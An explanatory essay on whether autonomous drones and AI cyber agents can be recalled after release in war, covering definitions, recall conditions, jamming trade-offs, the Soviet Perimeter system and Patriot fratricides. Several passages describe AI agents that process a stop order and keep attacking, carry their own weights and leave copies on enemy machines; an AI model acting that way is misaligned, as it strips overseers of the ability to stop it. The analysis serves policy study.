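# AI Weapons Released in War, and Whether They Can Be Recalled

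## What it means to release and to recall an AI weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Some of these systems are machines, such as armed drones that search an area for vehicles, and others are programs that attack computer networks. Weapons have found their own way to targets since at least 1943, when American torpedoes began homing in on German submarines by sound. AI lets such weapons look for more kinds of targets and search for longer. A state that has released one may later want to stop it because the war has paused or the weapon is attacking the wrong target.

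A hypothetical case shows what stopping these weapons involves. At six in the evening, a state that is losing ground launches 100 attack drones at the area behind the front where the enemy keeps its fuel, ammunition and trucks. The drones choose their own targets and carry fuel for a long flight. At the same time, the state releases an autonomous cyber agent into the network that runs the enemy's power grid. The agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks without continuous human direction. At six the next morning, the two governments agree to a ceasefire. By then, 60 drones have struck something or crashed. The other 40 are still live, some in the air and some on the ground with their engines off, waiting for a vehicle to pass. The agent has been working in the grid's network all night.

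To stop the drones, the state's commanders would have to find out which ones are still live and roughly where they are. They would have to get a message to all forty through whatever jamming the two armies have set up around the front. Each drone would have to authenticate the message, abandon its mission, and fly home or come down somewhere harmless. Any drone that failed to respond would have to be destroyed, and if it were over enemy ground, the commanders would probably have to tell the enemy where it is so the enemy could shoot it down.

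Russia claims to have done something similar. After Vladimir Putin agreed in March 2025 to pause strikes on Ukrainian energy sites, the Russian defence ministry announced that seven of its drones had already been in flight. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 19, 2025* (2025), the ministry claimed that ground-based air defences shot down six of them and a fighter jet the seventh. Reuters carried the same account from the Kremlin's spokesman. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire* reported that Ukraine counted as many as 145 drones and six missiles launched against it that night, so the claim, even if true, covers a small part of the attack.

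Recalling the agent in the power grid is different. The state would have to reach it through whatever channel it uses to report back, which the enemy's engineers may have cut. The agent would have to stop its attack. Someone would then have to find every machine on which it had left a copy of itself or a backdoor, and restore every setting it had changed. Because those machines belong to the enemy, the enemy's engineers would have to do most of this work, and they would have to trust their attacker to tell them where to look.

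### Release, recall and autonomy

Release is the moment after which a weapon can act on the enemy without a further human decision. It need not coincide with launch. A drone whose operator must approve the strike may fly for an hour before its release, while a mine is released when its crew activates it, perhaps months before it fires. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A human chooses the target or group of targets before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a human activates it. So at the ceasefire, the government in the example has no list of forty targets to cancel.

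Recall is any act by which the side that released a weapon stops it, such as turning it back, making it abort, switching it off or deleting it. Shooting down one's own drone counts as recall, but a drone falling because it ran out of fuel does not, since nobody acted. A stop order is a command sent to a released weapon to cease its attack.

The term "autonomous weapon system" has no settled meaning. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted test for whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum. The most cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and show that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a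 loose reading, even a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and posts messages at them.

Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could declare that it had no such weapons. Another definition that Lundgren and Wood examine requires kinetic force, which would leave out the agent in the power grid. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, also excludes cyber capabilities, along with mines. The broad definition is the useful one for discussing recall, because the owner of a minefield, a drone or a hostile program faces the same question of whether it can be recalled when the fighting is supposed to end.

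### How much a human still decides

Military writers distinguish three degrees of human involvement by where the human stands relative to the "loop", the process that runs from finding a target to attacking it.

- In the loop: a human must approve each attack, and without that approval nothing happens.
- On the loop: the weapon attacks by itself, but a human watches and can veto.
- Out of the loop: once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and no human either approves or vetoes.

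The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems can work on the loop. They can engage automatically when there are more incoming missiles than a crew could handle one by one, and operators can still override them. The 100 drones in the example are out of the loop if they fly without a working link to an operator, as some drones in Ukraine already do.

There is no sharp boundary between the last two degrees. *Warfare* (2026) calls the difference one of degree rather than kind, and asks whether a sentry gun becomes a supervised weapon merely because someone can switch it off. A person can use a veto only if they have enough time and a working connection to the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that a military system may act where communications have failed and faster than a commander can intervene. Such a weapon has no human on the loop in practice, even if it has one on paper.

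The degrees also apply to particular functions, as Lundgren and Wood stress, so one weapon can combine several. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone used in Ukraine, leaves the choice of target to a human and can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The operator of such a drone may be unable to change the choice of target ten seconds after making it.

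American doctrine anticipates a move from the first degree towards the second. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the doctrine's April 2026 revision, which foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Four conditions of a successful recall

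A recall succeeds only if someone knows in time that the weapon must stop, the order reaches the weapon, the weapon obeys, and no copies or lasting effects remain. The first three conditions resemble the general requirements for control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). It describes control as a loop of sensing, decision and intervention, which fails if one of these is missing or comes too late, and adds that the parts of a system must pursue goals compatible with those of whoever runs it. The fourth condition matters most for software, which can leave working copies of itself behind.

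To recall a weapon, someone must know in time that it needs to be stopped. This is easy in a ceasefire, because the government that must stop the weapon made the agreement itself. It is harder when a drone mistakes a row of ambulances for army lorries, because perhaps nobody is watching. Some weapons act too fast for even a watching operator to stop them. Work gives the example of the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. They hit within seconds of release, and supervising them would take 40 operators, one for each. He concludes that a general requirement to be able to switch weapons off at every step is neither realistic nor desirable, and might push commanders towards cruder, unguided bombs.

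**Reaching the weapon.** The US military once developed a weapon much like the drones in the example, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. It could fly out 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any target that matched its library. The Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high. Work writes that a data link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. When the first version of the US directive came out in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that it listed degraded communications, jamming (drowning out a radio signal) and spoofing (sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine) among the causes of failure.

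A weapon may receive a stop order and still not obey it. Faulty software may mishandle the order, or the weapon may reject it as a forgery. Checks for forgery are needed because an enemy would want to send false stop orders, but each added check is another that a genuine order has to pass. Some AI systems could also process a genuine order correctly and carry on regardless.

A complete recall leaves nothing behind. A drone that has switched itself off in a field still holds its explosive. A cyber agent may have left copies on machines that the recall order never reached, and a power grid whose settings it changed can fail days after the last copy is gone. Lundgren and Wood observe that some cyber-attacks are difficult to control once they have started.

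Because all four conditions have to hold, small doubts about each add up. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the recall would succeed about 66 percent of the time. A full recall also becomes less likely as the number of weapons grows. If each of the forty live drones had a 99 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all forty would stop would be about 67 percent, and even one strike after a ceasefire may end it. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which they seldom are, since one jammer can cut off a whole group of drones at once.

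Some published measures of human control can give a high score to a weapon that nobody can abort. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a weapon on five qualities and adds up the scores, using weights it describes as illustrative. The power to override counts for 0.30 of the total, more than any other quality, so a weapon that nobody can abort could still score up to 0.70 out of 1. The paper's scale for the override itself is more useful here. It assigns 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment.

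### Familiar weapons compared

The table ranks five older weapons from the easiest to recall to the hardest.

| Weapon | Known in time? | Does the order arrive? | Does the weapon obey? | Is anything left behind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed bomber | Usually; flights can last hours | Yes, by radio | Yes, if the crew does | No |
| Loitering munition with an operator link | Usually | While the link holds | Yes, if the software works | Perhaps an unexploded warhead |
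| Sea mine | Yes; it may lie for months | Usually no | Nothing to obey | The mine, until someone clears it |
| Worm | Often only after it has spread | Only if its makers built in a channel | Only copies that receive the order | Copies on unknown machines |
| Ballistic missile | Rarely; flight takes minutes | No | Nothing to obey | Only the damage |

A crewed bomber is the standard for judging whether a weapon can be recalled. Strictly speaking, it is not a released weapon until the bombs fall, because its crew is still making decisions. In June 2025, as a ceasefire between Israel and Iran faltered, Donald Trump announced that Israel's planes would turn around and head home (Newsday, 2025). Later that day he told reporters that they had done so (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran*, 2025). The pilots needed no special abort mechanism because they had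 radios and understood the order.

A loitering munition is an armed, expendable drone that circles an area until it detects a target, then destroys itself by crashing into it (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). With an operator link, it would score 0.5 on the override scale. The drones in the example rank alongside it while their links work. A drone that has lost its link and sits waiting by a road is more like a mine than a loitering munition.

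Sea mines come third because the side that laid them can clear them, even though most cannot receive an order. Clearing them takes a good chart and a few weeks, and puts the crews at some risk. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any that matched its stored signature. Friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept away.

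A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, has no such chart. Its makers may be able to halt the copies that check for instructions but still not know how many others exist. A ballistic missile ranks last because speed and gravity determine its path once its engines burn out, and missiles in service generally cannot accept an abort order. In the example, it would have landed more than eleven hours before the ceasefire. The ranking measures how far the owner can stop a weapon, not how long the danger lasts. A worm ranks above a missile even though it can go on spreading for years and the missile's flight is over in minutes.

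### Two kinds of AI system

The drones and the cyber agent both run on AI, but on different kinds, and a stop order meets a different obstacle in each.

A drone's target-recognition model is a small program that takes in camera images and puts out labels with a degree of confidence, such as "truck, 94 percent, upper left of the frame." It has no information about the war, the mission or the ceasefire. Ordinary flight software uses the label to steer. The model can run on a very cheap computer inside the drone; Transformer mentions the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's board. A stop order goes to the flight software, and can work only if that software has a working instruction for breaking off. The model's typical failure is to label the wrong thing as a target, which creates a need for recall but doesn't prevent it.

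An AI agent is built on a language model, a much larger program trained to continue text. Software around the model gives it a goal in words, runs the commands it writes, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle, so the system works out its own steps towards the goal. Designers can include a human in that cycle to approve actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which applies the three degrees of involvement to programming agents, found human approval in 36 percent of the public set-ups it examined, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial or otherwise hard to undo. An agent sent to work alone inside an enemy's network operates without that safeguard.

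The state can stop an agent by ending the program from outside or by sending it an order to stop. The first method works if the model runs on the state's own computers and only the commands travel to the enemy's grid. If the agent has taken its model weights with it (the file of learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can run), the state can only send the order. The model then processes that order as more text, alongside its goal, its earlier instructions and whatever the enemy has fed it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical unit under orders to "defend at all costs" that treats a recall as contrary to its objective and keeps fighting. A recognition model could not fail in this way, because it never processes orders.

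Real weapons may combine the two. Transformer describes drones whose onboard model makes the split-second judgement about a target while larger systems in distant data centres handle much of the rest. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2026 that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". If a language model only plans the raid from a data centre, its owner can switch it off, but each of the forty drones would still be running its own small recognition model.

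## Why a state might release a weapon it cannot call back

A state that chooses to release drones it cannot contact afterward gives up the chance to correct a mistake or keep a ceasefire. It will want something in return, such as an attack that the enemy cannot jam or a threat that the enemy will take more seriously. A government that expects to lose the war, or to face the same weapons from its rival, may care very little about giving up that chance.

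### Jamming and the price of a stop function

Any link that can carry a stop order gives the enemy something to block or imitate. If a drone turns back whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer instead of a missile. AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The designers of a cyber agent have a similar reason to omit the link, since every message the agent sends home gives the enemy a chance to detect it.

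A simple model shows when this reliability is worth the loss of control. Suppose a completed mission is worth V to the state. A recallable weapon aborts whenever the enemy blocks its link, which happens with probability j, so on average it is worth (1 − j)V. An irrevocable weapon always completes its mission. But with probability s, something happens after release that gives the state good reason to stop it, and the weapon then does harm equal to C, so on average it is worth V − sC. The irrevocable weapon is therefore better when jV is greater than sC.

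Suppose V = 100, j = 0.4, s = 0.05 and C = 500. The state then gains 40 (jV) from immunity to jamming and loses 25 (sC) from attacks it should have stopped, so the irrevocable weapon is the better choice. If the weapon might also black out a neighbouring country, raising C to 1,000, the expected loss doubles to 50 and the recallable weapon is better. The two are equally good when C is 800.

This comparison makes the irrevocable weapon look better than it should, because a state could also build a drone that continues its mission when jammed but obeys any stop order that gets through. Such a drone does unwanted harm only if it needs to be stopped while the enemy is blocking the link, which happens in 2 percent of missions if the two events are independent.

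| Design | Average worth if C = 500 | Average worth if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts when it loses its link | 60 | 60 |
| Cannot receive a stop order | 75 | 50 |
| Carries on without a link, but obeys an order that arrives | 90 | 80 |

The drone that can still receive a stop order does best in both cases. Forged stop orders could change that, but with C at 500, the irrevocable weapon would do better only if the enemy used forgeries to halt more than about 15 percent of missions. Jamming is a good reason to build a weapon that can work without a link, but a poor reason to build one that cannot receive orders.

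The numbers are invented, and s is the hardest to estimate because it grows with the time a weapon stays active. A drone with fuel for a few hours will usually be finished before anyone signs a ceasefire. A cyber agent that can survive for months may well outlast the war, in which case s is close to one and the irrevocable design is worth choosing only if the harm is small. The calculation also assumes that jamming is independent of the need to stop, which is a simplification. In a ceasefire the enemy has good reason to switch its jammers off, which helps a drone that can receive a recall order, but if the drone is attacking the wrong target in the middle of a battle, the jammers will probably be on.

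C includes only the harm that the releasing government cares about, so it excludes damage to a neighbour if the neighbour cannot penalise the government for it. The model also leaves out how the enemy responds to knowing that nobody can stop the weapon.

### Speed

A weapon that waits for human approval attacks later than one that doesn't, and a state has a limited number of people who can give that approval. Skilled people are especially scarce in cyber operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, a 2026 article on autonomous cyber agents, cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber-attacks became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, because the attackers had used up the tools they had prepared and turned to cruder methods. One deployment of capable agents might do the work of a whole organisation, with many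 copies attacking different targets at once. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption.

Speed is a reason to remove the human who approves each attack. It is a weaker reason to remove a stop function, which takes no time unless somebody uses it. Speed and recall conflict directly only when the attack ends before a person could react, as with the submunitions of the CBU-105, and in that case the state loses little by giving up recall because it would have come too late anyway. The drones and the agent in the example work for twelve hours, which leaves time to stop them. But a stop function is useful only if someone is monitoring the weapon, and a state that uses agents because it is short of skilled people may have no one to spare for this.

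### Threats that nobody can withdraw

In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can strengthen a threat by giving up its own freedom to back down. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also described a weaker version, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to a companion cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip.

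Nuclear threats have the same problem as the climber's. Once deterrence has failed, striking back at a nuclear-armed enemy may bring only more destruction, so the enemy may doubt that a leader would do it. A machine would strike back regardless, unless someone had programmed it to take the consequences into account. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer wired to enough bombs to destroy life on earth, which would set them off automatically if the enemy attacked. Kahn thought it would be frightening, persuasive and perhaps even cheap. He rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone.

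In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Each person read one of several Russian threats against NATO countries that might help Estonia. Some threats were vague, some explicitly promised nuclear use, and some added that an automated system would carry it out.

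Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. Automating the threat had a weaker additional effect. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want higher military spending. The public, but not the politicians, also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when a machine was in charge. Respondents were reacting to an imagined nuclear crisis, so the results give little support for automating other weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz advise states not to adopt such systems.

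A more basic problem with using Schelling's argument to justify an irrevocable attack is that a threat works because the enemy can avoid the harm by complying. Once the drones are in the air and nobody can stop them, agreeing to a ceasefire won't protect the enemy from them. A state that can recall its drones can offer to do so in negotiations. Commitment is therefore a reason to make the decision to attack automatic, so that the enemy knows what will follow if it crosses a line, but not a reason to make the attack unstoppable afterwards.

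Automatic decisions are dangerous because they are carried out just as firmly after a false alarm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an invented scenario in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into the drones that guard their borders. The drones then counterattack too aggressively, and the conflict escalates. The story proves nothing, but it illustrates a real weakness of the steering-wheel tactic, since a state that gives up control so that it cannot back down also loses the ability to correct a mistake.

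### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest thing to a real doomsday machine is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which entered Soviet service in January 1985. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and the communication links to the General Staff no longer worked, authority to launch passed to the duty officers in a protected bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

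Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was. One general said in 1992 that it would launch everything by itself. Another said that the high command had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. According to most later accounts, the officers in the bunker would make the final decision.

Perimeter is a weaker precedent for irrevocable weapons than its reputation suggests. According to Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, the system shut itself down if the links to the General Staff survived and no further sign of attack came within a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. The missiles it launched could not have been recalled, but this is true of all ballistic missiles.

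Perimeter was also a poor deterrent in Schelling's sense, because the Soviet government kept it secret. Outsiders learned the details from former officials only in the early 1990s. According to Yarynich, its main purpose was to keep Soviet leaders from launching too soon. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true.

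### A dead hand in cyberspace

A small country that cannot afford a system like Perimeter and the missiles behind it might still be able to afford software. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such a country may want a "cyber dead hand", an AI agent that retaliates without human input if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. They expect such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because cyber weapons get their coercive power from the threat of mass disruption. They also expect governments to deploy the agents before fully testing them.

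Writing in mid-2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they called a reliable version of its planning component "a technical possibility". Attackers have since come closer to using one. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about thirty targets, as Just Security recounts.

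Whether a cyber dead hand would deter an enemy is more doubtful than whether one could be built. To deter anyone, the small country would have to tell its enemy that the agent exists. Nuclear powers similarly advertise their submarines while hiding their positions. But an enemy can photograph a submarine and watch missile tests, whereas it cannot easily verify that an agent is hidden in its power grid. Proving the claim would mean showing where the agent is, and the enemy's engineers would then remove it. A routine software update might also remove it by accident, without either government knowing.

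Dubber and Lazar mention elsewhere that states can easily deny using cyber weapons, which attracts small powers for other purposes but doesn't help them deter an attack. Cyber coercion also rarely works. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states won political concessions only about 4 percent of the time from 2000 to 2014, usually when combined with sanctions or military threats.

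An agent set to attack when its country loses its internet connection could also be triggered by a damaged undersea cable when there is no invasion. Perimeter's designers faced the same problem and used sensors, a waiting period and officers in a bunker to address it. A small state could copy those precautions, but each relies on people or equipment that the enemy might destroy first, and the automatic system was supposed to work even after such losses.

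### Defeat and rivalry

A government that is losing a war may not expect to be in power when its weapons cause later harm. Suppose C in the model is 1,000 but the government gives itself only an even chance of surviving that long. It will count C as 500, and the irrevocable weapon again looks better than one that aborts under jamming. A government that ignores later harm altogether has no reason to include a stop function of any kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in passing that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet dead hand as a precedent for automating a launch.

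Some historical evidence suggests that defeat makes governments reckless. Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in 1991 set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and crews didn't put out the last fire until November. But leaders usually need other people to carry out such orders, and those people may expect to live with the consequences. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in March 1945, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed him. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who have to agree, so this check may be weaker in a future war.

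Rivalry can have a similar effect on a state that is not losing. Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the rule that humans must always choose targets, and that one told the Financial Times, "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The official's argument has force if human control makes weapons worse at fighting. But it has little bearing on the power to stop a weapon after release, which the rule does not cover and which an army can keep even if the weapon chooses its own targets.

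Being at war may also make a government less careful. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers create shortages and time pressure. They add that making an AI system reliably follow its owners' intentions is slow and expensive. A government at war might therefore deploy a capable but poorly controlled system sooner than it would in peacetime.

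Kempkey and colleagues call their hypothesis about loss of control the most speculative of their three, and they do not try to quantify it. They rate the argument about hasty deployment "plausible but highly conditional", and they consider the further claim that war makes failures harder to detect and correct the weakest part. They also acknowledge that a government at war might instead become more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure could be disastrous, and that safety measures might reduce performance only slightly. They are unsure whether wars add much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates.

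Their argument is mainly about AI in command, logistics and intelligence, so applying it to weapons requires a further inference. The war in Ukraine partly supports that inference, because jamming there has driven a shift towards drones that choose their own targets. But most of those drones fly for minutes or hours and then crash or explode, so they provide little evidence about whether a government would accept the risks of an agent that might run for months.

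### The case for restraint

Most commanders have good military reasons to want weapons they can stop. An army that has sent drones to attack any vehicle behind the front cannot safely advance into that area until the drones are gone. Commanders also change their plans, and a weapon they cannot redirect keeps carrying out the old one. Such concerns can outweigh a promising design, as they did when the Pentagon decided not to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System and when the Soviet high command reportedly rejected a fully automatic Perimeter. In 2026, while the United States was pushing for fully autonomous weapons, a senior American special operations officer still urged troops to make sure AI uses force only where they mean it to, according to Semafor.

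Software that cannot be recalled can also harm the country that releases it. Russian companies were among the victims of NotPetya, the destructive program that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. A government that depends on the same software as its enemy has a selfish reason to keep some control over what it releases.

Fear of escalation has restrained states too. Rival governments have attacked each other's networks for decades, and the attacks have rarely led to anything more serious. Just Security attributes this partly to careful calibration by human operators and to states' ability to "pause, redirect, or abort" an operation. If that is right, the ability to recall an attack has helped keep cyber conflict limited, and a state that gives it up makes escalation more likely for itself as well as its enemy. Recall's share of the credit is hard to determine because governments had other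 reasons for restraint, including the enormous damage open war would do and the existence of direct lines for managing a crisis.

These considerations make deliberately choosing an irrevocable weapon unattractive to most states most of the time. The exceptions are a government close to defeat, which may no longer care about the later consequences, and perhaps a small power that sees no other deterrent available. Other states are more likely to end up with an irrevocable weapon because its stop function fails. Just Security warns that the ways autonomous cyber agents fail are less well understood than those of older cyber tools, and a drone that obeys every order on a test range may never receive one at the front. A government could believe it had bought the weapon worth 90 in the table and learn at the ceasefire that it had released the one worth 75, or 50 if a neighbouring country had also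 lost power.

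## Getting a stop order to a weapon in time

A ceasefire may leave hours to get a stop order through. When a weapon picks the wrong target during an attack, someone has to notice the mistake, decide to stop the weapon and send the order, and the weapon has to authenticate it and break off, all within seconds.

AI software on drones in Ukraine recognises targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 kilometre in 36. Longer-range recognition therefore gives a supervisor more time to object, if the drone reports what it has found and the supervisor isn't also watching dozens of other drones.

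### Noticing and deciding

Operators of the American Patriot air-defence system can override its automatic mode and abort a missile in flight, as the US Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot crews nevertheless shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

One was a British Tornado flying back to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The UK Ministry of Defence estimates in its accident summary that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the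 aircraft because its flight path was changing. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reported that this crew also had little outside information, because parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.

Commanders reacted by adding a second check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of a command to fire. An interceptor launched at the false track, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18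 instead.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft. Their screens showed an incoming missile and a system responding to it, so they had no obvious reason to abort.

Such mistakes are hard to catch because they are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine attacking missiles and some 41,000 allied flights in thirty days. A supervisor could watch thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely and then have a minute to recognise the one the computer had misjudged. An American general, in an email that Hawley quotes, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Yet two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit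 friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18 percent rate unacceptable.

The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but Hawley, after more than 35 years of working with Patriot, thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He regards a system with a badly trained crew as fully automatic in practice. He would keep the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, but he wants longer training on difficult cases and crews who expect the system to be wrong. The loss of the F-18 supports his doubts, because it happened while an extra human check, added by commanders for safety, was in place. Hawley also thinks stricter control took Patriot out of the war, because after the second shootdown the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

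### Sending the order through jamming

An order to stop a drone usually has to reach it by radio, and a jammer near the front has an advantage because it is closer to the drone than the transmitter sending the order. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 5 kilometres from the drone arrives 100 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 50 kilometres away.

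A stop order is easier to get through than most military traffic because it is short. Live video might need 2 million bits a second. A stop order, including proof that it is authentic, might need only 800 bits, which a transmitter could spread over ten seconds. At the same power, each bit would then carry 25,000 times as much energy as a bit of video, so a receiver could pick it out of much stronger noise. A drone that has lost its operator's video link may still receive a stop order if its designers gave it a separate receiver for the purpose. The drone could receive the order without transmitting anything that would give away its position.

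Some drones in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them, instead of by radio. Jammers can't affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits the drone's range and sometimes breaks.

A drone that is spoofed, or sent false satellite-navigation signals, may obey an order to fly home but go to the wrong place. In 2012, a team from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in a similar way in 2011. According to an Iranian engineer, jamming cut the drone's control link so that it headed for home, and false position signals then led it to land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

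### What a drone does when it loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator, and they have four basic choices for this lost-link behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it costs the owner | How an enemy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack, and some risk to the owner's troops from an armed drone flying back | Jam the link to turn the drone around, then spoof its position |
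| Circle and wait | Fuel, time and exposure to air defences | Keep jamming until the fuel runs out |
| Land or crash | The drone, and perhaps the people underneath | Jam the link to bring it down, then study the wreck |
| Continue the attack | The chance to correct a mistake during the loss of contact | Jamming gains little, but decoys may still work |

An owner can very reliably recall a drone that returns, circles or crashes when it loses its link. If the drones in the example had worked this way over a continuous link, the commanders could have ended the attack by switching off their own transmitter, and jamming could not have prevented it. But the enemy could also have ended the attack by jamming the link. Jamming can't stop a drone that continues its attack without a link, but its owner can recall it only by getting a message through. Designers can't have both advantages, because the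 drone can't tell whether its owner has stopped transmitting or the enemy has jammed the signal.

Letting a weapon continue is attractive when its attack would otherwise fail. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That estimate is for navigation to the target, so an army could get much of the benefit while a human still chooses what to attack.

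A drone's response to losing contact can also change during the flight. It might return if it loses contact on the way, but continue once it has locked on to a target its operator approved. Until 2026, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only for this final stage, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian exile outlet's summary of New York Times reporting. If the drone continues without contact, nobody can stop it in the last few seconds, but a human has at least seen the target.

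### When the link comes back

Contact may fail for a minute and then return. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an enemy can also manipulate the moment when contact returns. He describes a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite position while decoys or smoke confuse its sensors. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, the target track steadies for a few seconds, and the link flickers back. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, the enemy can switch interference on and off to influence when the weapon may attack. Short bursts can also be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

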